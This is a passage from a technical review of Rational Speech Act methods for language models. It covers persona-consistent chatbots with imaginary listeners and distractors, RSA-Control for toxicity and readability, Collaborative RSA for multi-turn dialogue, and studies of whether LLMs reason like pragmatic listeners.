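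The memory's effect is much smaller when the chatbots write their own replies, raising the C score by only 0.01 to 0.02 over random distractors, barely more than the sampling error. This may be partly because α was 2 in those tests, which gave the listener less influence whichever personas were used.

### Do consistency labels come back in?

Kim and colleagues present their method as needing no consistency labels, which is true with random distractors. With the memory, whether it needs them depends on which of two ways they used to label the best distractor.

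In the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues picked the distractor that gave the human reply the lowest perplexity, which requires only ordinary dialogues. In the full paper, they picked it by Hits@1, with entailing and contradicting replies among the candidates. This requires labels for those replies, which Welleck and colleagues derived from triples that paid workers wrote for 10,832 persona sentences.

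The memory never receives a label that says "contradiction", and Hits@1 treats an entailing reply in first place as just as wrong as a contradicting one. In the full paper's version, however, the labels still affect the memory indirectly through the candidate set. If many of the wrong candidates contradict the persona, a distractor that makes contradictions unlikely will score better than it would against random replies.

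The memory's effect doesn't seem to depend on the consistency labels. For TransferTransfo, the memory lowered Contradict@1 from 28.8% to 18.4% in the workshop paper, where the labels came from perplexity, and from 29.7% to 19.7% in the full paper, where they came from Hits@1. The drop is about ten points in both papers, though other settings may have differed between them. A version of the memory trained without any consistency labels probably does about as well.

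### What the listener carries from one word to the next

Kim and colleagues also varied the world prior, the belief that the listener brings to each token. They compared three rules:

- Reset the prior after every token, so that all personas are equally likely again.
- Carry forward L0, the listener's updated belief (Equation 3).
- Carry forward L1, which multiplies L0 by the base speaker's probability for the latest token once more. This is the rule in Cohn-Gordon and colleagues' equations for captions.

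They ran TransferTransfo and Blender on the Dialogue NLI ranking test with each rule, over a range of β values, and measured Hits@1. Carrying L0 forward made a significant difference. Carrying L1 forward did about as well as resetting the prior, which leaves the listener with no memory. The workshop paper reports the same pattern for Lost in Conversation.

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had already found that memory hardly mattered for captions. Their system identified 68.0% of the target images with a carried-forward prior and 67.4% with a reset one. It isn't certain which rule they tested, because their equations carry L1 forward but they write twice that the prior comes from L0. Kim and colleagues followed the equations. If the captioning program instead used L0, its result suggests that the L0 rule can also make little difference, at least for images.

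Kim and colleagues attribute their result to double counting. The L1 rule uses the base speaker's probability for the current token twice, so in their view the prior reflects that token more than the reply as a whole. The L0 rule uses the probability once, and its prior retains more information about earlier tokens.

The listener does count every earlier token twice, but this makes it overconfident, not forgetful. The L1 rule gives each earlier token a weight of 1 + β and the candidate token a weight of β. The next table shows the listener's belief in the true persona just before a new token, with two personas and β = 1, assuming each earlier token was about 65% more likely under the true persona.

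| Earlier tokens | Prior reset | L0 carried forward | L1 carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With the L1 rule, the listener is nearly certain of a persona after three mildly informative words. Once it is certain of the true persona, it no longer corrects anything. If the first few words happen to favour the wrong persona, it becomes just as certain of that one. Overconfidence therefore seems a better explanation than forgetting, as it does for the fall in Hits@1 at large β. At β = 1, the L1 rule weights earlier tokens as heavily as the L0 rule does at β = 2. But overconfidence doesn't explain why this listener and one with no memory should score about the same, and the experiment can't settle the question. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare the three rules on replies that the chatbots wrote themselves.

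### Distractors that differ in a few words

The 2020 paper describes generating distractors, rather than selecting them, as an important next step. Kim and colleagues did this in their 2021 study of empathetic replies, in which the listener has to tell the real conversation from copies that differ only in the words that caused the emotion.

To build such a distractor, a program has to know which words to replace. Kim and colleagues trained a model called the generative emotion estimator on messages labelled only with a single emotion, such as sadness. The model infers from those labels which words were responsible for the emotion. They reason that people don't learn to recognise the causes of feelings from word-by-word labels either. To check the model's choices, they built EmoCause, a set of about 4,600 messages from EmpatheticDialogues with the cause words marked, 2.3 per message on average.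 It covers 32 emotions and is used only for testing.

In an example with invented numbers, a user says that the flu spoiled a vacation, and the chatbot's next word could be "vacation" or "flu". The base speaker gives "vacation" a probability of 0.04 and "flu" a probability of 0.02. A random distractor is a conversation about something else, so both words are very unlikely under it (0.001 each). The focused distractor is edited to replace the flu but keep the vacation, so only "flu" is unlikely under it.

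| | "vacation" | "flu" |
|---|---|---|
| Base speaker's probability | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Listener's probability for the true conversation, random distractor | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Weight at α = 2, random distractor | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Listener's probability for the true conversation, focused distractor | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Weight at α = 2, focused distractor | 0.010 | 0.018 |

With the random distractor, both words become more likely relative to generic ones, because both show that the chatbot is responding to this conversation, but "vacation" remains the most likely. With the focused distractor, "vacation" no longer gives the listener any information, so the chatbot talks about the flu.

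Kim and colleagues added focused distractors to several of the best chatbots of the time, including a fine-tuned version of Blender. They report that the replies became more focused by both automatic measures and human judgement. Their published code can also run Blender with random distractors, or with α = 0, which turns the listener off.

A more focused reply isn't always more empathetic, since it can repeat the word "flu" and still be unsympathetic. The code can also use separately trained models to score replies on interpretation and exploration, two measures of empathy.

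Editing could also produce distractors for personas, for example by changing only "I have blonde hair" to "I have brown hair". However, if one distractor changes every sentence in the persona, the first mention of the cats may make the listener so certain of the true persona that it no longer prevents contradictions about hair colour. A separate distractor for each sentence avoids this, because mentioning the cats rules out only the distractor without cats. But it also weakens the correction. In the earlier hair example, a single distractor with brown hair required an α of about 1.65 before the chatbot said "blonde". With five distractors, of which only one has brown hair and the rest give the same probabilities as the true persona, the required α is about 5.6. The chatbot would also have to run six times for each token instead of twice.

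Current language models could write the altered sentences, but the results might need checking. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026), language models propose descriptions of a target and judge whether each is true of the target and of the distractors, and the system then selects the most informative description. Judging literal truth was harder for the language models than the other steps. An altered persona is useful only if it really conflicts with the original, and deciding whether it does requires the same kind of judgement.

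## Experiments that vary the rationality parameters

Kim and colleagues searched for good settings by trying α at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16; β at 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1, 2 and 4; and worlds of two, three and five personas. They published the best settings, along with a set of curves for β and one worked example for α, so much of the evidence about the two parameters comes from which settings worked best.

### Raising β

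The curves plot Hits@1 on the Dialogue NLI ranking test against β. At β = 0, the pragmatic speaker ranks replies exactly as the base speaker does. Moderate values raise Hits@1, but large values lower it again for both TransferTransfo and Blender, and Kim and colleagues advise keeping β at or below 1. Their workshop version already included that limit in its definition of the listener, although they plotted values up to 4.

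The advice seems sound, although the drop is more likely due to the listener's overconfidence than to the short-sightedness that Kim and colleagues suggest. They give no numbers alongside the curves, and they didn't publish a similar sweep for replies that the chatbot writes itself.

### Raising α

Kim and colleagues show how TransferTransfo's reply to one message changes with α. The persona has five cats that are very special to it, works in construction and enjoys building houses. The message comes from the high-school student in the earlier example, who hopes to play professional soccer.

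| α | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | "i'm a construction worker. i'm going to be a vet." |
| 2 | "i work construction. i'm a construction worker." |
| 8 | "construction work is great. i build houses for my cats." |
| 10 | "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets", followed by fragments and stray letters |

With no listener, the chatbot's second sentence departs from the persona. At α = 2, the chatbot leaves out the vet and repeats itself. At α = 8, it fits three persona facts into a grammatical reply, which portrays the character best of the four. At α = 10, it uses so many persona words that the sentence becomes incoherent. Kim and colleagues describe α as controlling how much the chatbot copies from the persona. The chatbot ignores the soccer in all four replies.

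This one example can't establish a general breaking point between α = 8 and α = 10. Under greedy decoding, a slight rise in α can change one early token and, with it, the rest of the reply, so another message might break at 5 or stay coherent at 16. This reply also breaks in a slightly odd way. By the time it has mentioned five cats and building houses, the listener should be almost certain of the persona and have little influence left. My best explanation is that the base speaker causes the errors by then, because it has to continue a sentence unlike anything in its training data.

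### Different settings for ranking and writing

Kim and colleagues used α = 8, which looks attractive in the example, only to rank existing replies. The next table lists their chosen settings, along with those from their 2021 study of empathetic replies. Every setting uses a world of three possibilities. The last column gives αβ, which determines how strongly an undecided listener affects a token's probability.

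| Task | Chatbot | α | β | α × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, Dialogue NLI | All three | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Writing, PersonaChat | ControlSeq2Seq | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | TransferTransfo | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| | Blender | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Writing, empathetic replies | MIME | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| | DodecaTransformer | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| | Blender | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

On persona data, the listener is therefore weighted between four and thirteen times more heavily in the ranking test than when the chatbot writes. The large falls in Contradict@1 come from the stronger setting. Kim and colleagues don't report Contradict@1 at the weaker settings, so the ranking results probably overstate how much protection users would get.

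In the invented hair example, the chatbot needs an α of about 1.8 to replace "brown" with "blonde" at β = 0.9, 2.8 at β = 0.5 and 4.3 at β = 0.3. Of the settings with α = 2, only TransferTransfo's would correct the mistake. The ranking setting would also correct it easily.

Fluency is one reason for the gap. In a ranking test, people wrote all the candidates, so a high α can only change the order of human-written sentences. When the chatbot generates its own text, the same α can rank any token in the vocabulary first, including one that makes the sentence disfluent. Raising α didn't always improve ranking either, since α = 16 was tested and wasn't the best value.

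The choice of metric is another reason and may matter as much. Kim and colleagues chose the setting for ranking replies by Hits@1 and the settings for writing them by F1, which measures word overlap with the human reply. Human replies often leave the persona out, so mentioning it does little to raise a chatbot's F1 score. In the soccer example, the human wrote about having played in high school. The replies at α = 2 and α = 8 each share only the word "i" with that answer, so their F1 scores barely differ, although one reply is clearly better. The best F1 score at α = 2 is therefore weak evidence that higher values of α lead to worse replies.

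Choosing α by the C score wouldn't have solved this. A chatbot can raise its C score by reciting the persona, so this would probably have led to an α that is too high. None of the three metrics measures only contradictions.

The 2021 study suggests that α could have been raised above 2. Kim and colleagues searched α from 1 to 4 and β from 0.5 to 1, with one trial for each setting. Blender's best α was 4, the top of the range, so a higher value might have done better. Human raters scored its fluency at 3.57 out of 4 with the listener and 3.46 without. The other two chatbots' fluency scores also rose slightly. With only 100 test messages and modest agreement between raters, these small rises are weak evidence of improvement, but there is no sign that the listener harmed fluency.

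The distractors may explain why α = 4 did no harm there. They were copies of the conversation with a few words replaced, so most tokens had nearly the same probability under all three versions and the listener had little effect on them. A randomly chosen persona differs from the true one in every sentence, so the listener affects many more ordinary words. If that is right, the best α depends on the distractors as well as the chatbot, and a value tuned for one kind of distractor won't suit another.

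### Which data chose the settings

Ideally, researchers choose settings on one set of conversations and test them on another. Kim and colleagues don't mention a separate set for either choice. Their two persona tests, the writing test and Welleck and colleagues' Dialogue NLI ranking test, both draw on PersonaChat's validation conversations. This pool is small, with 1,000 conversations and 100 personas according to *What makes a good conversation?* (2019).

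This probably matters little for ranking. Kim and colleagues used one setting for all three chatbots, which reduces the risk of overfitting. They also chose that setting by Hits@1, whereas the main result is a fall of 12 to 17 points in Contradict@1 with random distractors. A setting that scored well on Hits@1 by luck is unlikely to produce such a large change in Contradict@1.

The writing settings are less well supported, because Kim and colleagues chose a separate β for each chatbot and the gains in F1 were tiny. The chosen values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 follow no obvious pattern. They could reflect real differences in how sharply each chatbot's probabilities respond to a persona, or they could be noise.

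In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues suggest that future systems should learn the rationality coefficients. RSA-Control, which Wang and Demberg published four years later, uses a simpler method that recalculates α at every token by a fixed rule.

### RSA-Control: prompts in place of personas

RSA-Control steers a language model towards an *attribute*, such as polite or easy language. One prompt describes the attribute, and other prompts describe the distractors. To reduce toxicity, Wang and Demberg use a target prompt describing "polite, respectful, peaceful and clean language" and six distractor prompts, one each for general toxicity, severe toxicity, sexual content, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

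At each step, the listener compares how likely the latest token is after each of the seven prompts and updates its belief about which one is in force. This is the calculation in Equation 1 with β = 1. The speaker then combines that belief with the probabilities of the model that is writing the text:

$$S_1(w_n \mid w_{<n}, c, a) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(w_n \mid w_{<n}, c)\; L_0(a \mid w_{\le n})^{\alpha}$$

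Here a is the target attribute, wₙ is the next token, and c is the content the text must be about, such as a news article to summarize. The content appears only in the first factor, so the writing model takes it as input but the listener doesn't.

Wang and Demberg tested this choice by putting the summarizing instructions and the article into the listener's prompts. The listener then no longer improved much on prompting alone, probably because a long article makes the same words probable whatever style the prompt specifies, so the listener has little to compare.

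In persona chatbots, the listener does see the conversation, and a long one could obscure the difference between personas in the same way. But a reply such as "yes, five" identifies a cat owner only to a listener that has seen the question. Kim and colleagues didn't try hiding the conversation from the listener.

### An α that changes with each token

A fixed α applies the same strength to every token, whether or not the token has anything to do with the attribute. Wang and Demberg instead let α vary between a basic value α₀ and a maximum α₀ + α₁. Before choosing a token, the program looks at the leading candidates with no control (α = 0) and with basic control (α = α₀). It then calculates two ratios:

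$$r^{c}=\frac{P_{\text{LM}}(\text{candidate under }\alpha_0)}{P_{\text{LM}}(\text{candidate under }0)}\qquad r^{a}=\frac{L_0(a\mid\text{candidate under }\alpha_0)}{L_0(a\mid\text{candidate under }0)}$$

The first ratio measures how much of the writing model's approval survives basic control, and it is normally at most 1. The second measures how much basic control raises the listener's belief in the target attribute, and it is normally at least 1. The α for this token is

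$$\tilde\alpha=\alpha_0+\frac{r^{c}}{r^{a}}\,\alpha_1$$

α stays near its minimum if basic control already achieves a lot or has major drawbacks, and rises if basic control changes little. The following values are invented, with α₀ = α₁ = 10 and one leading candidate in each condition.

| Effect of basic control | Model's probability, before → after | Listener's belief, before → after | rᶜ | rᵃ | α used |
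|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, large cost | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 11.6 |
| Small gain, small cost | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 18.2 |
| Same candidate leads | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

The actual program uses the five most probable tokens instead of one. In the published examples, α is at or near its minimum for most tokens and rises mainly at the start of clauses and at nouns and verbs that matter to the meaning. Wang and Demberg conclude that the rule identifies the places that need more control.

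The examples don't fit the formula very well. In one, α is 10.0 for the word "to" after "I'm not going". Almost any model would rank "to" first there with or without control, and in that case the formula gives 20 for a single candidate. The difference probably comes from how the program combines its five candidates, which Wang and Demberg don't explain. The rule may work in practice, but their explanation for why it works needs more support.

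### Less toxic text, at a price

Wang and Demberg tested the method by having GPT-2 add 20 tokens to each of 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. They used Perspective, an online service, to score the resulting text for the six kinds of toxicity, and a larger language model to measure its perplexity. The table shows the results for GPT2-large, with toxicity averaged over the six kinds.

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
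|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large alone | 22.2% | 27.5 |
| With the polite prompt | 25.1% | 28.8 |
| Self-Debias | 11.1% | 39.3 |
| RSA-Control, α from 10 to 20 | 10.3% | 38.6 |
| RSA-Control, α from 15 to 25 | 8.8% | 42.5 |
| DExperts (trained helper models) | 4.1% | 40.5 |
| GeDi (trained helper model) | 3.5% | 50.5 |

In the second row, asking GPT2-large for polite language made it slightly more toxic, but a listener that compares such prompts cut toxicity by more than half. Similarly, a chatbot can use a persona badly and still have probabilities that help a listener recognise the persona.

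RSA-Control reduces toxicity but raises perplexity, and increasing α strengthens both effects. It does slightly better than Self-Debias, which also relies on prompts and suppresses the tokens that a toxic prompt makes more likely. DExperts produces less than half the toxicity of the stronger RSA-Control setting, with lower perplexity, so a team that can train helper models has little reason to prefer the listener for this task.

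RSA-Control's advantage over Self-Debias also shrank as the model grew. With α from 10 to 20, its average toxicity was 2.5 points lower than Self-Debias's on the smallest GPT-2, 1.6 lower on the medium one and 0.8 lower on the large one. On GPT2-XL, the largest at 1.5 billion parameters, it was 0.9 points higher. The listener always ran on the smallest GPT-2, so it may work best when the model generating the text is also small, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

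On the three smaller models, but again not on GPT2-XL, an α that adjusts between 10 and 20 balanced toxicity and perplexity better than fixed values in that range.

The best example of the adjustment working is a prompt that ends "because you would have to be an". With α fixed at 10, the model continued with "idiot". With α fixed at 20, it wrote "etiquette expert", which is harmless but strained (perplexity 51.5). The adjusting version wrote "unusually good listener" (perplexity 32.7). On another prompt, a fixed α of 20 produced a few words of thanks and then a string of control characters, much like the persona reply that broke at α = 10.

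Three computational linguistics students rated continuations of 50 prompts and judged 67% of GPT2-large's to be toxic, compared with 28% of RSA-Control's with α from 10 to 20. Fluency hardly changed, from 4.61 to 4.69 out of 5, but coherence with the prompt fell from 4.73 to 4.40. This suggests that the rise in perplexity comes more from a change of subject than from bad grammar. Wang and Demberg argue that a model has to leave the topic and style of a toxic prompt to avoid toxicity. This argument doesn't justify lower coherence in a persona chatbot, which should stay in character and still answer the question.

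The listener's belief is also easy to inspect, which helps when choosing α. Wang and Demberg plot it word by word for one example, in which the estimated toxicity rises at a swear word and falls after "gracious" and "happy".

A test of social bias shows that the same range of α can suit one kind of bias and be too strong for another. The test measures how often GPT2-large prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so the ideal score is 50%. Adding the listener improved the occupation score from 66.9% to 52.3%, but it moved the nationality score further from the ideal, from 47.8% to 37.7%.

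### Readability on a chat model

GPT-2 doesn't follow instructions reliably, so any control method can easily improve on it. Wang and Demberg therefore also tested Llama-2-7b-chat, which is trained to follow instructions, on 11,490 news articles. They asked it for a three-sentence summary, either for a primary-school student or for a college professor. They then added a listener that had to distinguish two prompts, one asking for a story for the student and the other for a research abstract for the professor. Higher reading ease means simpler text, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summaries.

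| Summary | Reading ease | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| No audience given | 53.6 | 34.6 |
| Prompt for a student | 76.1 | 28.6 |
| Same, with listener, α from 5 to 15 | 78.6 | 25.7 |
| Same, with listener, α from 10 to 20 | 79.6 | 25.0 |
| Prompt for a professor | 51.7 | 33.7 |
| Same, with listener, α from 5 to 15 | 49.2 | 31.1 |
| Same, with listener, α from 10 to 20 | 48.8 | 31.0 |

For the student, the prompt alone raised reading ease by 22.5 points. The listener added at most 3.5 more and lowered ROUGE-L by another 3.6 points. For the professor, the prompt alone had little effect, and the listener's effect of about three points was larger but still small.

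Part of the fall in ROUGE-L reflects the change in vocabulary. When people rated summaries of 20 articles, they ranked the listener's versions as easier or more formal, whichever was intended. They also found them about as informative and faithful as the prompted ones. An automatic check also showed no loss of factual consistency.

Even so, one of the published summaries suggests that a high α may introduce factual errors. The article is about the National Trust, a British heritage charity, and its property Ickworth House. The formal summary produced with the listener calls them the "National Institute of Trust" and "Iackworth Hall", and it gets an art historian's first name wrong. The prompted summary has the names right. The listener scores tokens without access to the article, so it may have favoured tokens that merely look more formal over the correct names.

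The results also vary between models. With α from 10 to 20, the listener raised the reading ease of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's simple summaries by 6.1 points, more than for Llama 2. But it also made Qwen's formal summaries slightly easier to read, although they were meant to become harder. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered the reading ease of formal summaries by 5.9 points, twice the effect on Llama 2.

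None of these experiments gave a model a persona. Toxicity, bias and readability also differ from most persona facts because tone and style affect many words in a text, while a claim about hair colour may depend on one, so the values of α are hard to compare. A mildly polite word might raise the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.55, which multiplies the word's weight by about 4 at α = 15. A mention of five cats might raise it from 0.33 to 0.95, which multiplies the weight by more than 4,000 at α = 8. This is consistent with GPT-2 staying fluent at values that broke the persona reply, and it means the ranges from RSA-Control shouldn't be used unchanged in a persona chatbot.

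### Extra layers and computing cost

Wang and Demberg tried a second layer of listener and speaker in the toxicity test, with α fixed.

| Speaker | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, α = 5 | 43.9% | 29.1 |
| Two layers, α = 5 | 26.3% | 50.7 |
| One layer, α = 20 | 23.0% | 42.7 |

They conclude that the extra layer has an effect similar to raising α. On these figures it is a poor substitute for doing so, since one layer at α = 20 gives both lower toxicity and lower perplexity.

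Another option is to write many complete continuations and have the listener pick one. On 100 prompts, picking from 200 continuations still did much worse than token-by-token control. A single continuation written with the listener was about as good as the least toxic of 20 ordinary ones. These results support intervening at every token.

For the simple summaries, Llama 2 had to compute three sets of probabilities per token, one for the writer and one for each of the listener's two prompts. On a single A100 graphics processor, the time per token rose by 17.9%, from 0.028 to 0.033 seconds, and memory use rose by 22.7%. Adjusting α requires no further runs of the model, because the ratios used to adjust it come from probabilities that the program already has.

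The delay is small because the processor can handle the three prompts in parallel. The extra computation could slow a server more if its processors are already full of other users' requests. The listener's prompts were also short because they left out the article, whereas a persona chatbot has to process the whole conversation under every persona. Kim and colleagues report that Blender took 0.4 hours to answer the EmpatheticDialogues test set with a listener and two distractors, but they give no time for Blender alone.

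## Multi-turn RSA and how well language models reason about listeners

The imaginary listener in the 2020 method starts each reply with no opinion about who is speaking. In a real conversation, each side knows things the other doesn't and learns a little from every turn. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extended RSA to this situation. In its running example, a patient knows the symptoms, a doctor knows medicine, and together they must find the diagnosis.

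### Beliefs that carry over between turns

Collaborative RSA gives each participant some private knowledge, written m_S for whoever is speaking and m_L for whoever is listening. The shared task has a correct answer, y. Both participants know in advance how likely each combination of m_S, m_L and y is, and this prior, P, stays fixed throughout. With uₜ for the current utterance and wₜ for everything said before it, the model maximises this gain at each turn:

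$$\mathcal{G}=H_S(U_t\mid M_S,W_t)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[V_L],\qquad V_L=\log L(y\mid u_t,m_L,w_t)-C(u_t)$$

H is the entropy of the speaker's choices and C is the cost of an utterance, as in the rate-distortion account of standard RSA. Standard RSA rewards the speaker when the listener recovers what the speaker had in mind, but here the reward depends on whether the listener reaches the right answer to the task. A patient therefore gains nothing by mentioning a symptom that wouldn't affect the diagnosis.

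Two updates maximise the gain:

$$S(u_t\mid m_S,w_t)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{m_L,\,y}B_S(m_L,y\mid m_S)\,V_L\Big)$$

$$L(y\mid u_t,m_L,w_t)\propto\sum_{m_S}B_L(m_S)\,P(m_S,m_L,y)\,S(u_t\mid m_S,w_t)$$

The speaker doesn't know what the listener knows, so it averages over the possibilities, weighted by its current belief B_S. The listener weights each thing the speaker might know by its own belief B_L and by how likely a speaker who knew it would be to choose that utterance, then adds up the support for each answer. The program repeats the two updates until the gain stops rising, and the participants swap roles for the next turn.

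B_L(m_S) is the product of the probabilities of the speaker's earlier utterances, assuming the speaker knows m_S. B_S combines the prior with the same kind of product for the other participant.

A small version of the card game that Estienne and colleagues used illustrates these products. Two cards in a row each have a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One player sees only the letters and the other sees only the numbers. They must find out whether any card is A1, and where. Suppose the letter player names the position of an A at random, or any position if there are none. The number player sees a 1 on the first card and a 2 on the second, so only the first card can be A1.

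| Letter player's cards | Belief before | After "position 1" | After a second "position 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Probability that card 1 is A1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A listener with no memory of earlier turns would stay at 0.75 however often the other player repeated the message.

### The criticism of the persona method

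Estienne and colleagues argue that earlier uses of RSA in dialogue, including the 2020 persona method and RSA-Control, treat the conversation history wrongly. Those methods give the history to a language model and then apply ordinary RSA at each turn. In terms of the gain, this maximises H(Uₜ, Wₜ | M), the entropy of the current utterance and the history together. Estienne and colleagues say the speaker should instead be conditioned on the history, which gives H(Uₜ | M, Wₜ).

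The objection is weaker than it sounds because the two entropies differ by H(Wₜ | M), which depends only on past turns. The current speaker can't change this term, so with the same listener both versions have the same best utterance. The 2020 method also conditions on the history in practice, because its base speaker and its listener both take h as an input when they assess a token.

A more important difference is that Collaborative RSA uses B_L to treat earlier turns as evidence about who is speaking, whereas the persona listener reads the history without using it this way.

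Carrying that belief over in a persona chatbot would reduce repetition, because a listener already convinced by earlier replies would give the chatbot little reason to mention its cats again. But it would do almost nothing to prevent contradictions.

### Card games and diagnoses

Estienne and colleagues ran 500 rounds of the card game with α = 2.5. The example in their paper has six cards and six turns. They compared Collaborative RSA with a literal listener, a listener that ignores the conversation, and a version that has private knowledge but no beliefs from earlier turns. Collaborative RSA found the right answer most often and gained the most information from the dialogue.

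Another experiment added a rule against returning to a position the players had already moved on from. The rule helped the version without beliefs as the conversation went on but made no difference to Collaborative RSA, which suggests the beliefs already capture what the rule adds. When α was 1 or less, all the iterated versions ended up choosing at random, which fits the turning point at α = 1 in standard RSA.

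The game is an easy setting for the model because both players follow the same equations, so each player's assumptions about how the other behaves are exactly right. The game also requires a lot of computation. With six cards, each update covers up to about 172,000 cases (64 × 64 combinations of private knowledge × 7 answers × 6 utterances).

For the medical test, Estienne and colleagues used MDDial, a set of doctor–patient dialogues written from templates. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, supplied the starting speaker by giving a probability to each utterance on a fixed list. The table covers 1,878 dialogues, again with α = 2.5. Perplexity here measures how well each model predicts the utterances in a dialogue, so it can't be compared with the per-token figures for persona chatbots.

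| Model | Perplexity | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60.835 | 7.9% |
| Standard RSA | 15.395 | 8.5% |
| Collaborative RSA | 15.362 | 8.5% |

Standard RSA accounts for almost all of the improvement in perplexity. The gain in diagnosis is about 11 dialogues, which could be chance. Estienne and colleagues think the two RSA versions produce such similar results because the doctor's estimate of what the patient knows stays nearly uniform, which makes the two versions' equations almost identical.

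A July 2025 preprint had reported a much larger advantage. On 65 dialogues, Estienne and colleagues measured a speaker entropy (lower is better) of 8.18 for Collaborative RSA, 14.27 for standard RSA and 18.00 for the language model. The published results deserve more weight because they cover far more dialogues.

Estienne and colleagues call the resulting behaviour more "consistent", meaning consistent with the shared task. Neither experiment uses a persona. The patient's list of symptoms is the closest thing to one, since a patient could contradict it, but the experiment doesn't count such contradictions.

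Applying the model to an open-ended chatbot would also require a new way to keep replies fluent. The language model only provides the starting point for the updates, and the gain does not penalize drifting away from it. This is harmless when every utterance comes from a fixed list, but a chatbot that writes token by token would need something like the divergence penalty in the persona method.

### Do language models speak like RSA speakers?

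A simpler option than adding equations is to have the language model predict how a listener would react. *CRAFT* describes a speaker in which a single language model both proposes utterances and judges how well they convey the intended meaning. Whether this helps depends on how well the model does each task.

In an early test, *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) compared Llama3-8B-Instruct with an RSA speaker in 2,940 reference games. Each game described seven pieces of furniture in words, and the speaker had to identify one of them. Both models scored the same 386,510 descriptions, some proposed by the language model and the rest generated by a set of rules.

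The scores were only loosely related. When a rule decided which descriptions were true, the average correlation within a game was 0.30, and the average rank correlation was 0.74. The rankings matched partly because both models could separate the language model's proposals from the rule-made descriptions. Among those proposals alone, the rank correlation ranged from about −0.25 to 0.50. Llama tended to prefer full descriptions to short ones that would have been enough, and changing α from 0.2 to 3 didn't alter the result.

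Jian and Siddharth concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call the model a pragmatic speaker. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers one small model from 2024. It also didn't include human listeners. People often give more detail than RSA predicts, so a speaker can differ from RSA and still communicate well.

### Judging a reply and producing one

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on three tasks, each with a speaker version and a listener version. The first used German questions that rest on a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. The speaker had to reject the assumption, and the listener had to judge whether an answer had done so. In the second, also in German, the speaker chose between two words, such as "the" and "a", and the listener judged whether a sentence used the right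 one. In the third, the speaker completed a logical conclusion with a colour, and the listener judged whether a conclusion followed.

The table shows the percentage correct for some of the models, with judging before producing. The figures for false assumptions come from the harder of two datasets.

| Model | False assumptions | Word choice | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 10 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
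| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 / 21 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| GPT-4o | 63 / 38 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 82 / 100 | 5 / 32 |

Many models were better at judging (the listener's role) than at producing (the speaker's role). The word-choice task gives the fairest comparison because guessing would score 50% in both roles. Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners on that task, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in the table, did better as speakers. In the deduction task, guessing scores 50% for a listener but much less for a speaker, so Llama's 51% as a listener is no evidence of skill. Claude's 5% is also misleading, because only about 5% of its judgements were in the required format.

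The word-choice results suggest that a listener could help when a model writes a word by default but correctly judges it wrong on reading it. Many models did this with "a". A chatbot that writes the likeliest hair colour despite its persona makes a similar mistake, which it might catch by checking its own draft. However, judging an item correctly often didn't predict producing it correctly. On the easier set of false assumptions, GPT-4o gave a good answer to 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of the others, but for Llama the figures were 6% and 22%.

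These results concern a listener that answers a question about a text. The imaginary listener in the 2020 method is calculated from the speaker's own probabilities, and the two listeners can give different results.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested for this kind of disagreement in 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but sound absurd, a problem the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. They described 12 situations a speaker might be in and asked each model how likely the speaker was to say such a sentence in each one. In separate prompts, they gave the model the sentence and asked which situations the speaker might be in. A listener that reasons about its own speaker should pick only the situations in which that speaker would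 use the sentence.

Without step-by-step reasoning, only three of the 12 models matched their own speaker in all 12 situations, and with reasoning only one did. Reasoning made the listeners accept more of the situations that their speakers ruled out. The share they accepted rose from 2–34% across the model families to 27–58%.

In one situation, a woman has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still doesn't believe it. As speakers, most of the models would have her say that it isn't safe, but as listeners they treated "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" as something she might say. The models seem to have relied partly on training text about Moore's paradox, which this sentence illustrates. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

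Matching in every situation is a strict standard, and larger models may do better. Still, the study shows that prompting a model to act as the listener isn't equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to its speaker. The listener in the 2020 method can't have this mismatch, because Equation 1 derives it from the speaker. But this also means it can't detect a contradiction that the speaker's word probabilities don't reflect, whereas a prompted listener might.

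### Reranking whole replies

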